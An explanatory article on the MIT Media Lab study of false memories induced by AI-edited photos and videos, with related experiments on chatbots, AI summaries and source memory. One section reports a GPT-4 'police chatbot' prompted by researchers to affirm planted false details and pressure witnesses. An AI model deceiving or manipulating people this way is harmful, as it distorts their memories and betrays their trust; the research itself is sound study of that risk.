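# Confidence in AI-induced false memories: the MIT Media Lab study

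## What was reported in October 2026 and where the finding comes from

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that people who had looked at a set of photographs, and then at versions that AI software had altered, misremembered the originals more often than other people did and felt surer of their mistakes. The finding came from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studies how people and technology interact. Pattie Maes, a professor there, had described the experiment to the *Washington Post* for an article of 15 October, and other outlets reported it within days. Psychologists call such mistakes false memories and have been producing them in experiments since the 1970s.

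Yildirim (2026) described the procedure in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, published in the technology magazine Gizmodo. Participants viewed a series of photographs and took a break, after which some saw the same photographs again and others saw AI-altered versions. On a later memory test, those who had seen altered versions made more errors about the originals and were "overly confident in their false recollections". Montoro (2026) reported in *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos*, published by the Argentine outlet Infobae, that the study used 24 photographs and had 200 participants. The pictures included a wedding, a street and a race, and the AI edits changed facial expressions, added soldiers and tampered with signs of climate change. Montoro also reported that Maes considers all of this very dangerous.

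On the hardware site HotHardware, Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the work a "recent MIT study". A week later, a Ukrainian retelling, InternetUA's *ШІ здатний змінювати спогади людей* (2026), exaggerated the finding a little by saying that participants expressed absolute confidence in their false memories. The most confident group's average confidence in its wrong answers was 5.4 on a scale that ran to 7. Yildirim's account is accurate but incomplete, because it describes two groups and the experiment had four. Two of the four groups watched short AI-generated videos, and the group whose videos were made from edited pictures made the most errors and was the most confident in them.

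### The paper behind the coverage

Montoro's details are enough to identify the source. It is an experiment by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, and Maes is the last of its five authors. They too showed 24 pictures to 200 people. One picture was of a wedding, and the researchers later asked whether the bride was smiling in the original. In others they changed a runner's ethnicity, added a military vehicle or took away melting ice. (Montoro has this last edit backwards, with the software adding signs of climate change.)

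*Synthetic Human Memories* first circulated in September 2024 as a preprint, a manuscript posted before a journal or conference publishes it. It was formally published on 25 April 2025 at the CHI conference in Yokohama, the main meeting for research on how people use computers. According to both versions' abstracts, people who watched AI videos of AI-edited pictures had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, and their confidence in those memories was 1.19 times as high.

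The press had noticed the experiment before October 2026. *New Scientist* ran a story on AI tweaks to photos and videos on 26 September 2024, the month of the preprint. Almost a year later a Bloomberg columnist, Flam (2025), interviewed two of the authors for *AI Doesn’t Just Lie — It Can Make You Believe It* and described the experiment group by group. Flam got the video groups slightly wrong, writing that one of them watched videos made from wholly AI-generated images. Every video was made from one of the 24 photographs, either untouched or edited. In April 2026 a writer for Longreads (2026) telephoned Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist among the five authors, about AI-generated video, and gave this experiment as the example of her recent work with the Media Lab.

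Maes does not seem to have been describing anything newer. The MIT Media Lab's own page on this research, *AI-Implanted False Memories*, lists three studies: two on chatbots and this one on images and video. None is later than April 2025, and no newer MIT experiment of this design has come to light. October 2026 is therefore the date of the coverage, not of the result. Montoro's article suggests that the confusion arose because the *Washington Post* had presented the MIT experiment alongside newer research on political events, crimes and films.

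Stories about the experiment from 2024, 2025 and 2026 all describe the same 200 people, so the later stories do not confirm the finding. Pataranutaporn and colleagues edited the pictures with the 2024 versions of Adobe Photoshop's AI tools and animated them with the 2024 version of Dream Machine, a video generator from Luma. The experiment cannot show whether the more convincing pictures and videos of 2026 would mislead people more, though it is natural to suspect that they would.

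### False memory and the misinformation effect

Pataranutaporn and colleagues define a false memory as a recollection of something that did not happen, or one that differs from what did. The review *Visual memory* has nearly the same definition. False memories range from whole invented episodes to small errors about a scene that a person really did see, such as the expression on a face. In Loftus's best-known study, participants thought and wrote about four events from their childhood, one of which, getting lost in a shopping mall, had never happened. Six of the 24 came to remember it, according to the philosophical article *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*.

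The MIT experiment tested for small false memories. Participants answered questions about details of photographs. None of the questions concerned an invented episode in their own lives, like the shopping mall story that headlines about AI planting fake memories bring to mind. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory and counted "unsure" separately. This is a generous way of counting, because it includes wrong guesses by people who had only forgotten a detail. Even participants who saw only the unedited pictures gave about two wrong answers out of twelve, which is hardly surprising after a quick look at 24 photographs. The effect of the AI images can therefore be seen only by comparing the groups.

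The experiment follows a pattern that Loftus helped to establish almost fifty years ago. In the classic version, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed people a series of slides of a traffic accident. A University of Saskatchewan textbook describes the scene: a small red car drives along and then hits a pedestrian. The research used 1,242 participants across five experiments and a pilot study. The review *False memories in forensic psychology* sets out the procedure in the form that has since become standard:

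1. Participants watch the event. At an intersection they see, for example, a stop sign.
2. They then read a text or answer a questionnaire about what they saw. For some of them the wording mentions a yield sign, which was never there. For the others it mentions the stop sign, or just a traffic sign.
3. In a final test they choose between the stop sign and the yield sign, with instructions to go by the original event.

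People who have read about a yield sign choose it more often than people who have not. Loftus and colleagues tested memory with yes-or-no questions and with a choice between two options, and misleading information lowered accuracy on both. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in a public database of repeated experiments, lists a successful replication from 2025, in which misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

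This is the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that people encounter after an event changes what they later report about it. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a study of how academics use the word "misinformation", points out that since 2016 most writers have used it for false claims in politics and on social media. In Loftus's research, which grew up around eyewitnesses and courtrooms, misinformation can be a detail as minor as the wrong road sign, and nobody has to intend a deception. A phone that automatically edits a holiday picture could in principle supply misinformation in this older sense. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had both automatic and deliberate edits in mind when they designed their experiment.

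The MIT Media Lab study keeps the three steps of the 1978 work but changes the materials. Participants saw original photographs instead of accident slides, then edited pictures or videos instead of misleading text, and the test was again about the originals. The result is more striking than a straight repeat would be because participants knew that the second set consisted of "filtered" versions, and a label marked the pictures as AI-enhanced. This gave them a reason to keep the two sets apart, but many still mixed them up.

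Later information can also interfere with memory in a way that counting errors does not detect. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* treats the misinformation effect as part of a broader pattern in which anything a person learns after an event, true or false, affects how they remember it. If a witness did not notice the sign but later reads, correctly, that it was a stop sign, they may come to believe they remember seeing it. They would then answer the test correctly while being wrong about how they know the answer, and they may be quite sure of both.

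### Confidence, calibration and resolution

In these experiments, confidence is how sure a person says they are of an answer. The MIT participants rated their confidence after each question, from 1 ("extremely lacking confidence") to 7 ("extremely confident"). Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected these ratings because, they argue, someone who is sure of a false memory may persuade other people of it and may be more open to further misinformation.

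Judging whether someone is too confident requires comparing their confidence with how often they are right, and there are two ways to do this. Suppose Ruth and Omar look at a photograph of a street and later answer ten questions about it, such as what colour a door was or how many people were at the bus stop. After each answer, they state how sure they are as a percentage. Each gets seven answers right.

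| | Ruth | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Confidence in each right answer | 70% | 85% |
| Confidence in each wrong answer | 70% | 35% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. Ruth's calibration is perfect because she was 70% sure of ten answers and seven of them were right. Omar's is worse. He was underconfident about the answers he was 85% sure of, which were all right, and overconfident about those he was 35% sure of, which were all wrong.

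Resolution is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Omar's is far better than Ruth's, because anyone who ignores the answers he was only 35% sure of discards all three of his mistakes and no right answers. Ruth's resolution is zero because she sounds equally confident whether she is right or wrong, so a listener can't tell which three answers to doubt. Omar is the more useful witness for someone who has to act on another person's memory, even though Ruth is better calibrated and they scored the same.

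If Ruth sees an altered version of the photograph before the test, three of her right answers might turn into wrong ones while she still says 70% to everything. Only four of her ten answers would then be right, so she would be overconfident by 30 percentage points even though her confidence hadn't changed. If Omar sees the altered version too, he might still get seven right but now be 85% sure of his three mistakes as well. He would make the same number of errors as before, but he would no longer be less sure of his wrong answers than his right ones, so his resolution would drop to zero. An altered picture could cause either problem without the other, so a study that counts only errors would miss the change in Omar, and a study that looks only at average confidence would miss the change in Ruth.

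Yildirim's phrase "overly confident" is, strictly speaking, a claim about calibration. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the groups' average confidence ratings for wrong answers, and found that people who watched videos of edited pictures gave higher ratings than the control group. They calculated neither calibration nor resolution. Their scale also has no percentages, so a rating of 5 does not mean that someone expects to be right five times in seven, or at any other rate.

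## The image and video experiment and its confidence results

Participants rated their confidence in every answer, so the researchers could compare confidence in correct and false memories. People in the control group were noticeably more confident when they were right, but this difference almost disappeared among those who watched videos of edited pictures. For anyone who has to rely on another person's memory, this is more worrying than the rise in confidence alone.

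Pataranutaporn and colleagues described the experiment in full in a 2024 preprint. The preprint's main results match those in the abstract of the published *Synthetic Human Memories*.

### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 200 people living in the United States through CloudResearch, an online service that finds participants for studies. Half were women and half were men. They ranged in age from 20 to 73, with an average of 38. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they filed a description of it in advance.

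The consent form warned participants that the study might involve deception, and the study did mildly deceive them. The introduction said they would look at some images, then at "filtered" versions of the same images, and then give feedback on the filter, but the feedback was really a memory test. People who think they are judging a photo filter have little reason to memorise the pictures, so the task was more like scrolling through a phone than sitting an exam.

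Each participant first had two minutes with the 24 original pictures and could swipe back and forth through them, much as on Instagram. That works out at five seconds per picture. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Psychologists call this a filler task, and it keeps people from going over what they have just seen. After the game came a second set of 24, which depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned each person:

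- The unedited images group (the control) saw the same 24 pictures again.
- The edited images group saw the 24 pictures with AI edits to 12 of them.
- The videos of unedited images group saw five-second clips made from the 24 originals.
- The videos of edited images group saw five-second clips made from the set with the 12 edits.

All four groups saw a label describing the second set as AI-enhanced, even the control group, whose pictures AI had not altered. The researchers made most of the clips with the video generator's automatic setting and wrote prompts only for the few pictures it did not animate well.

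Participants then answered 24 memory questions, one for each picture. The experiment therefore tested memories that were only minutes old. The researchers did not retest anyone later to see whether the mistakes, or the confidence in them, had lasted.

### The edits and the questions

The researchers chose pictures of the kind that people come across online, such as politicians shaking hands, views from a trip and a portrait of a NASA astronaut. They avoided anything that might damage a reputation or stir up American politics. Their edits fell into three types. Some changed people: a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity, the gender of one person in a group. Others changed the environment, by removing melting ice, altering the time of day or replacing the background. The rest changed objects, by adding a military vehicle, taking away military uniforms or adding a stop sign. (The stop sign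 may be a nod to the 1978 slides, since Loftus worked on both studies.)

For example, a participant in the edited images group sees the original wedding photograph for a few seconds, plays Pac-Man, and then sees a version in which the bride's expression is different. In the test, the participant sees the photograph with the important detail masked, next to the question "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" The participant agrees, disagrees or says that they are unsure, and then rates their confidence. If the answer fits the edited face and not the original, it counts as a false memory.

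A participant in the control group answers the same question after seeing the original face twice. The second look should help memory, so some of the difference between the groups may come from this extra practice rather than from harm done by the edit. The standard procedure avoids this problem by including participants who read only about "a traffic sign", but the MIT experiment had no comparable neutral group, such as one that saw the pictures only once.

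The researchers balanced the questions so that some asked about details the edits had added and others about details the edits had removed. This stops people who tend to agree with everything from seeming to have more false memories than they do. But the wording "Did you remember seeing" causes a problem with the removed details. Suppose the original showed a man in military uniform and a participant has no memory of the uniform. "Disagree" is then an honest answer, and the participant may be very sure of it, yet it counts as a false memory. People in the edited groups were more likely to be in this position because they had seen the uniform once, while the control group had seen it twice. Some of the extra false memories may therefore be forgetting.

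### More wrong answers, but no more doubt

The main analysis covers the 12 pictures that had an edited version. The table gives the average share of answers of each kind.

| Group | Wrong | Unsure | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited images (control) | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% |
| Videos of unedited images | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% |
| Edited images | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% |
| Videos of edited images | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% |

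Out of 12 answers, the control group got an average of 2.3 wrong, the group shown edited images 3.8, and the group shown videos of edited images 4.6. Both differences from the control group are statistically significant. If the groups were really alike, the probability of a difference at least this large (the P-value) would be below 0.001 in each case.

People in the edited groups answered "unsure" about as often as everyone else, even though seeing two conflicting versions of a picture might reasonably have made them less willing to commit to either. But more of their definite answers were wrong. The error rate among definite answers was about 22% in the control group and 47% among people who watched videos of edited pictures, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

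Editing the pictures raised the error rate more than animating them did. The edits added 12.5 percentage points among people who saw still pictures and 15 among people who saw videos. Turning the pictures into videos added about 7 points when they were edited and fewer than 5 when they were unedited, and the researchers did not report the latter difference as significant. The evidence is mixed for the researchers' conclusion that video makes the distortion worse. The two groups that saw edited images or videos did not differ significantly in their number of false memories, but the video group gave significantly fewer right answers (P = 0.0078).

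The other 12 pictures served as a check. Nobody saw an edited version of these, so if random assignment had worked, all four groups should have done about equally well on them. The groups did not differ significantly in errors (P = 0.715) or in confidence in false memories (P = 0.784). This makes it unlikely that the researchers had happened to put people with poor memories, or unusually confident people, into the edited groups. It also suggests that the AI edits affected only how people remembered the edited pictures, rather than making them more careless or confident in general.

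### Confidence in right and wrong answers

On the 7-point scale, 4 meant "neutral", 5 "somewhat confident" and 6 "very confident". Average confidence in false memories was 4.54 in the control group, 4.38 for videos of unedited images, 5.03 for edited images and 5.41 for videos of edited images. The last group, which made the most errors, was therefore about halfway between "somewhat" and "very" confident in its false memories, while the control group was a little above neutral.

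A test across all four groups found a significant difference in confidence (P = 0.0354), though the evidence was much weaker than for errors. (The preprint has "P>0.05" beside the 0.0354, which must be a misprint.) In pairwise comparisons, videos of edited images produced higher confidence than the control (P = 0.0139), videos of unedited images (P = 0.0150) and still edited images (P = 0.0235). The researchers reported no other significant differences.

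The group that saw edited still images was, on average, about half a point more confident in its mistakes than the control group. The effect may well be real, but a gap of that size could also be chance, so the experiment does not establish that edited still images make people more confident in their mistakes. Most accounts leave out this uncertainty, including Yildirim's and IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post* article.

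The MIT Media Lab's own summary also credits edited images and videos together with raising confidence, so the journalists are not really to blame for doing the same. In the preprint's discussion section, the researchers went further and wrote that edited images "instilled a misplaced sense of certainty", which is more than their test supports.

Confidence in correct memories did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.170), and neither did confidence in "unsure" answers. It is possible to estimate the averages for correct memories from another number that the researchers published, a weighted score that adds up each person's confidence ratings for right answers and subtracts the ratings for wrong ones. The control group's weighted score averaged 32.1. Its 2.27 wrong answers, at 4.54 each, would have taken away about 10.3 points. The 7.94 right answers must then have contributed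 about 42.4 points, or 5.33 each. The same calculation for the other groups gives nearly the same result:

| Group | Confidence in wrong answers | Confidence in right answers (estimate) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited images (control) | 4.54 | 5.33 | 0.79 |
| Videos of unedited images | 4.38 | 5.33 | 0.95 |
| Edited images | 5.03 | 5.37 | 0.34 |
| Videos of edited images | 5.41 | 5.35 | −0.06 |

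These estimates are rough because they multiply group averages instead of using each person's ratings, and the averages for wrong answers depend on how the researchers handled people who made no mistakes. Still, they show fairly clearly that confidence in wrong answers rose to about the level of confidence in right answers, which stayed the same.

In the control group, someone who knew nothing about the pictures could have done a little better by trusting the more confident answers. In the group that watched videos of edited pictures, this would no longer have helped much, if at all, even though nearly half of the definite answers were wrong. Roughly the same thing happened to Omar after he saw the altered photograph. The comparison isn't exact, because Omar's resolution describes one person, and these are averages over about 50 people. If people who are confident about everything made most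 of the extra errors, the gap between the averages would narrow even if no individual's resolution had changed.

The averages may also combine two kinds of error. Some are ordinary wrong guesses, which people usually make without much confidence, and the control group's errors must be mostly of this kind. People who watched videos of edited pictures made about 2.4 more errors each than the control group. If the rest of their errors were ordinary ones, made with the control group's average confidence of 4.54, their confidence in the extra errors would have to be a little over 6, or "very confident", for their overall average to reach 5.41. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the two kinds separately. But a modest rise in average confidence could come from a few planted details that people felt very sure about, with no change in their confidence in ordinary mistakes.

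### Which edits misled people most

The researchers also broke down the errors by what the edit had changed. They treated this analysis as exploratory and did not test the differences between types of edit for significance.

| What the edit changed | Unedited images | Videos of unedited images | Edited images | Videos of edited images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
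| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Environment | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

Changes to people produced the most false memories in every group, but the researchers argue that environmental details are the most vulnerable because errors about them grew by the largest factor. They give this factor as 2.2, but their percentages make it 3.5. The control group made very few mistakes about environments, so even a moderate increase produces a large ratio. In percentage points, changes to people had the largest effect, with a rise of 26 points from the control to the videos of edited images, compared with 24 for environments and 21 for objects. These figures give little support to the researchers' suggestion that memories of people are harder to distort further.

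Adding or removing an object in a still picture raised errors by only about 5 percentage points, but a video of the same edited picture raised them by 21. Perhaps a military vehicle is easier to overlook in a still picture than in a video. The evidence for this difference is weak, however, because the reported percentages imply that each type of edit had only three pictures, so one unusual picture could substantially change the result for its type.

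The breakdown by type leaves out three of the 12 edited pictures. Subtracting the three types from the totals shows that the control group got about 31% of the questions on these pictures wrong, and the group that watched videos of edited pictures got about 39% wrong. The questions were hard for both groups, and the edits made them only a little harder. The headline doubling therefore averages pictures on which the edits had very different effects, and another set of 12 might have given a noticeably larger or smaller figure.

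The researchers also sorted the 12 pictures by subject, with four each from daily life, the news, and documentary or archive material. The number of false memories differed significantly between the groups of participants in all three categories, so the effect does not depend on one kind of photograph.

### Errors despite the label

Social media platforms have begun to label AI-altered content, and the researchers included a label partly to see whether it would help. Flam noted that people formed false memories despite the label.

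The label did not prevent the effect, but this is only limited evidence against labels. Everyone saw the label, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have made even more mistakes without it.

The label did not tell people what had changed in a picture, or whether anything had, since it also covered the 12 unedited pictures. A participant who took it seriously would have had to distrust all 24 pictures equally. A label reading "AI changed the bride's expression" would have been a much fairer test of whether warnings work. The researchers recommend more active labels that prompt people to think about whether a picture is accurate, though they didn't test one.

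### Age, scepticism and familiarity with filters

At the end of the session, participants answered questions about themselves. The researchers used a regression model to estimate how each trait was related to the number of false memories, holding the other traits constant. Only age had a significant relationship (P = 0.01). Younger people had more false memories, and each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer. The researchers call this effect small. It is small per year, but a 30-year age difference corresponds to nearly one false memory per person, which is a fair amount when the control group averaged 2.3.

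The researchers suggest that the age difference arises because younger people have seen more AI-filtered media and so trust it more. Their data do not support this very well, since participants' self-rated familiarity with image filters and AI filters had almost no relationship with the number of false memories (P = 0.650). The researchers also suggest that younger people may pay attention differently when they take in information, which the experiment did not measure.

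Scepticism did not have a significant relationship with false memories either (P = 0.169), and the researchers take this to mean that even people with a critical view of the media may be vulnerable. But their questionnaire measured scepticism by asking people how far they agreed that the official media provides false information, that the World Health Organization hides its true interests, and that the rich manipulate the press. Someone could hold these beliefs without habitually checking pictures for signs of editing, and vice versa, so the result provides little evidence about whether that habit would help.

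Gender, education and how people rated their own memory made no significant difference. With 200 participants, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected, so these results do not show that everyone is equally at risk. The researchers call all of these traits "moderating factors", which would normally mean that they change how strongly the edits affect people, but the reported coefficients relate each trait to the number of false memories overall. They therefore can't show whether younger participants were more easily misled by the edits or made more mistakes whatever they saw. The model also leaves out confidence, so it can't be used to tell who was most likely to be sure of their false memories.

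## Other experiments on AI, memory and confidence

In their two chatbot experiments, the Media Lab's researchers also measured how confident people were in their memories. People who talked to one chatbot were more confident in their false memories than a control group, while those who talked to the other were less confident even in their accurate ones. Researchers elsewhere have since studied AI-written summaries and how well people remember which ideas were their own.

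### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, wanted to know whether an AI interviewer could distort a witness's memory. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera recording of an armed robbery at a shop. It lasted two and a half minutes and nobody could pause it. After a round of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups:

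- The control group went on to the memory test without any interview.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on an online form. Five of the questions were misleading.
- The scripted chatbot group got the same 25 questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. It moved from one question to the next without comment.
- The generative chatbot group got the same questions from a "police chatbot" running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which commented on their answers.

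The misleading questions followed a method Loftus used in 1975, in which a question about one thing includes a false detail about another. One question was whether there had been a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Someone trying to recall a camera is not thinking about the car, and may accept that detail without noticing.

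GPT-4's comments reinforced the false details because the researchers had written its prompt to do this. On the five misleading questions, the chatbot treated the planted detail as correct. It told participants who answered yes to the question about a camera that they were right, that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and that their attention to detail was commendable. It also pressured participants who resisted. When one wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo (none did), the chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," and added that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. In the memory test, that participant reported seeing a tattoo.

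The test had 25 questions, with answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). An answer on the "yes" side to any of the five critical questions counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people took the same test again.

| Group | False answers, same day | False answers, a week later | Confidence score, same day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.475 |
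| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.838 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.811 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of users. The 36.4% comes from an average of 1.82 false answers out of five. The generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either the survey or the scripted chatbot, so its comments added to the effect of the misleading questions.

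The confidence score runs from 0 to 3 and reflects how close the false answers were to "definitely yes". It was about twice as high in the generative chatbot group as in the control group. However, people with no false memories evidently scored 0, so a group's score also rises when more of its members have one. Confidence in true memories hardly varied. It was 2.26 with the generative chatbot and 2.28 in the control group, and the four groups did not differ significantly (P = 0.129). In the image experiment, too, confidence in false memories rose while confidence in true ones did not change.

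It is less clear that AI caused the extra confidence. The survey group, which had only filled in a form, also scored significantly higher than the control group. The generative chatbot group scored slightly higher than the survey group, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.671). The experiment therefore shows that misleading questions raised the confidence score on the day of the interview, but not that a chatbot's praise raised it further.

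The evidence for the generative chatbot's effect is stronger a week later. By then the control group's score had risen to 0.684, and the survey and scripted chatbot groups no longer differed from it significantly. The generative chatbot group scored 1.12, which was still significantly higher than the control group (P = 0.00424). It was also significantly higher than the scripted chatbot group, which scored 0.792 (P = 0.0336). This is the experiment's best evidence that the feedback itself had a lasting effect on confidence.

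The control group's errors nearly doubled over the week, which is odd because nobody had interviewed them. Chan and colleagues suggest that these participants confused the video with things they had imagined or heard suggested. Some of those suggestions may have come from the first memory test, which included questions such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. The control group had therefore already encountered the false details once before taking the second test.

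It is also hard to know how much of the effect was memory. A participant just told by a police chatbot that the records mention a tattoo may answer "yes" out of deference, without picturing one. This is less likely because the false answers were as common a week later, but participants could still have been deferring to what they remembered the chatbot saying.

The researchers also looked for traits associated with false memories. People with less experience of chatbots formed more of them, but so did people with more experience of AI technology in general. Neither age nor trust in the AI was significantly related to false memories in this experiment, although younger people had more of them in the image experiment.

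### False facts in an ordinary conversation

The police chatbot told people outright that their wrong answers were right. The false information was less conspicuous in the Media Lab's second chatbot experiment. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further. The other four read an honest summary of the article, read a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one.

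The honest versions make this a better design than the image experiment, which had no group that saw the material only once. The researchers could compare people who reviewed the article without errors, people who reviewed it with errors mixed in, and people who didn't review it.

Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading conversations increased them significantly more. But according to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident of the five groups, including in their true memories. Pataranutaporn told Flam that people given misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the article's real content.

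Some of the lost confidence may therefore have been justified, since people who remember less of an article ought to be less sure of what was in it. But they were also less confident in the true information they did recall, so a listener who relies on confidence would be more inclined to dismiss the parts they had right.

One possible reason the result conflicts with the witness experiment is that the police chatbot marked people's answers, while the misleading chatbot in *Slip Through the Chat* worked false statements into a discussion of something people had just read. Some of them may have noticed that parts of the conversation didn't match the article and started to doubt the rest. Nobody has tested this explanation, and each group had only 36 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily. PsyPost also notes that the article had no personal relevance for participants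 and that the researchers tested memory immediately.

### AI summaries of a car accident

Misleading summaries did less harm than misleading conversations in the Media Lab's experiment, but they can still do a lot of harm. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Kohno (2026) reused the stop sign and yield sign from the 1978 experiments. Sim and Kohno are at Georgetown University and Eiger is at the University of Washington. They used two nearly identical 25-second animated clips of a red car driving up to a junction and hitting a pedestrian, one with a stop sign and the other with a yield sign.

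SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers first checked how well AI models could describe the clips. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five from each model for each clip. Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and 19 left out the collision. Twelve added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. This small sample, from two models and one prompt, can't give a general error rate for AI summaries, but it shows that serious mistakes can occur without anyone trying to mislead.

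In the memory experiment, 331 participants watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary and answer 12 two-option questions. Among those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right road sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) presents these figures as recall of "key scene details", but they come only from the question about the sign. Participants did much better on whether it was day or night, with 96.6% correct. SmarterArticles takes this as evidence that people remembered the clip and had replaced only one piece of it. That may be right, but a road sign takes up much less of the picture than daylight does, so many people may never have had a firm memory of the sign to replace.

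SmarterArticles also describes 44.8% as worse than a coin toss. If the researchers split participants about evenly, the figure has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points, so it is not clearly below the 50% that guessing would give. A result near 50% could mean that most people were guessing, or equally that about half trusted their memory and the rest trusted the summary. Confidence ratings could help distinguish these cases, since people who are guessing should be unsure. The abstract gives no results for confidence, so this section uses the study as evidence about errors.

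The researchers also introduced the errors in the misleading summaries deliberately. They took AI-generated summaries, removed the sentences about details that differed between the clips, and replaced them with AI-generated text that gave the wrong version. This let them control exactly what was false, but the experiment does not show how people's memories are affected when a summary leaves out the collision, which was by far the most common serious failure.

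The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News, neither the stated source nor people's trust in AI or familiarity with it affected how many were misled. This tests the effect of disclosure more directly than the image experiment, in which everyone saw the AI label. In an older experiment that Chan and colleagues mention, a social robot gave people wrong information before a word-recognition test and influenced them about as much as a human did. Knowing that a source is a machine gives people reason to doubt it only if they expect machines to be less accurate than people.

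### Remembering who had the idea

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who work with a chatbot can later tell which ideas and sentences were their own. Psychologists call this source monitoring, which means working out where something in memory came from. Unlike participants in the experiments described so far, these people had received no false information. The researchers, at the University of Bayreuth and Aalto University, presented their results at the 2026 CHI conference.

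Their 184 participants first produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They worked alone on half of the problems and with a chatbot on the other half. Then they wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. When participants used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting words, so it was clear who had written what.

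About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they judged whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and did the same for the wording. They also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 ("very unsure") to 100 ("very sure"). Fewer than one in ten had guessed beforehand that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work, so few can have kept notes.

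The table shows the estimates for judgments about where the idea came from. The last column is the difference in average confidence between right and wrong judgments.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence | Gap between right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 | 10.6 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 5.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 1.7 |
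| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 | 0.8 |

People did worst when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence; they usually claimed the idea as their own. The test probably encouraged this mistake because it displayed only the sentence, and someone who recognises their own writing can reasonably assume that the idea was theirs too. People were much better at judging who had written the sentence, with between 79% and 92% correct in every combination.

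Confidence was slightly lower whenever AI had been involved, which contradicts the idea that AI always makes people surer of their memories. Between the first and last rows of the table, accuracy falls by 55 percentage points, but confidence falls by only 5 points out of 100. Participants seem to have sensed that AI had made the task harder, but not how much harder.

Participants also could not tell which of their judgments about an idea's origin to doubt, but only in mixed work, where either the idea or the wording was theirs and the other was the chatbot's. When they had done everything themselves, they were about 11 points more confident in right judgments than in wrong ones. In mixed work, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. For AI ideas in the participants' own words, higher confidence even went with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.094). Confidence about who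 had written the sentence remained somewhat informative in all four combinations of idea and wording source.

At the end, participants estimated what share of their judgments had been right. Their estimates averaged 1.12 times their real accuracy for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. This overestimate can't be attributed to AI, because each person gave only one estimate for ideas and one for sentences, each covering work done both alone and with the chatbot. People also overrate their memories without AI. In this experiment, they said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had seen, even though the researchers had chosen distinctive sentences that should have been easy to reject.

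### Where the results on confidence agree and clash

These experiments do not support a general rule that AI makes people more confident in their memories. Confidence in false memories rose in the witness experiment and the image experiment. Both come from the Media Lab and share several authors, and no comparable experiment by an independent group is covered here. Confidence fell in *Slip Through the Chat*, which is by largely the same team, and in *The AI Memory Gap*.

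The studies measured different kinds of confidence. In the image and witness experiments, confidence rose for details the researchers had planted, and participants had encountered direct support for the wrong answer, either a picture of the altered face or a police chatbot's statement that the car existed. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* had no such support, and they had an obvious reason to hesitate over every item because they knew they had used a chatbot for half the work. AI could make someone both surer of one planted detail and less sure of their memory in general.

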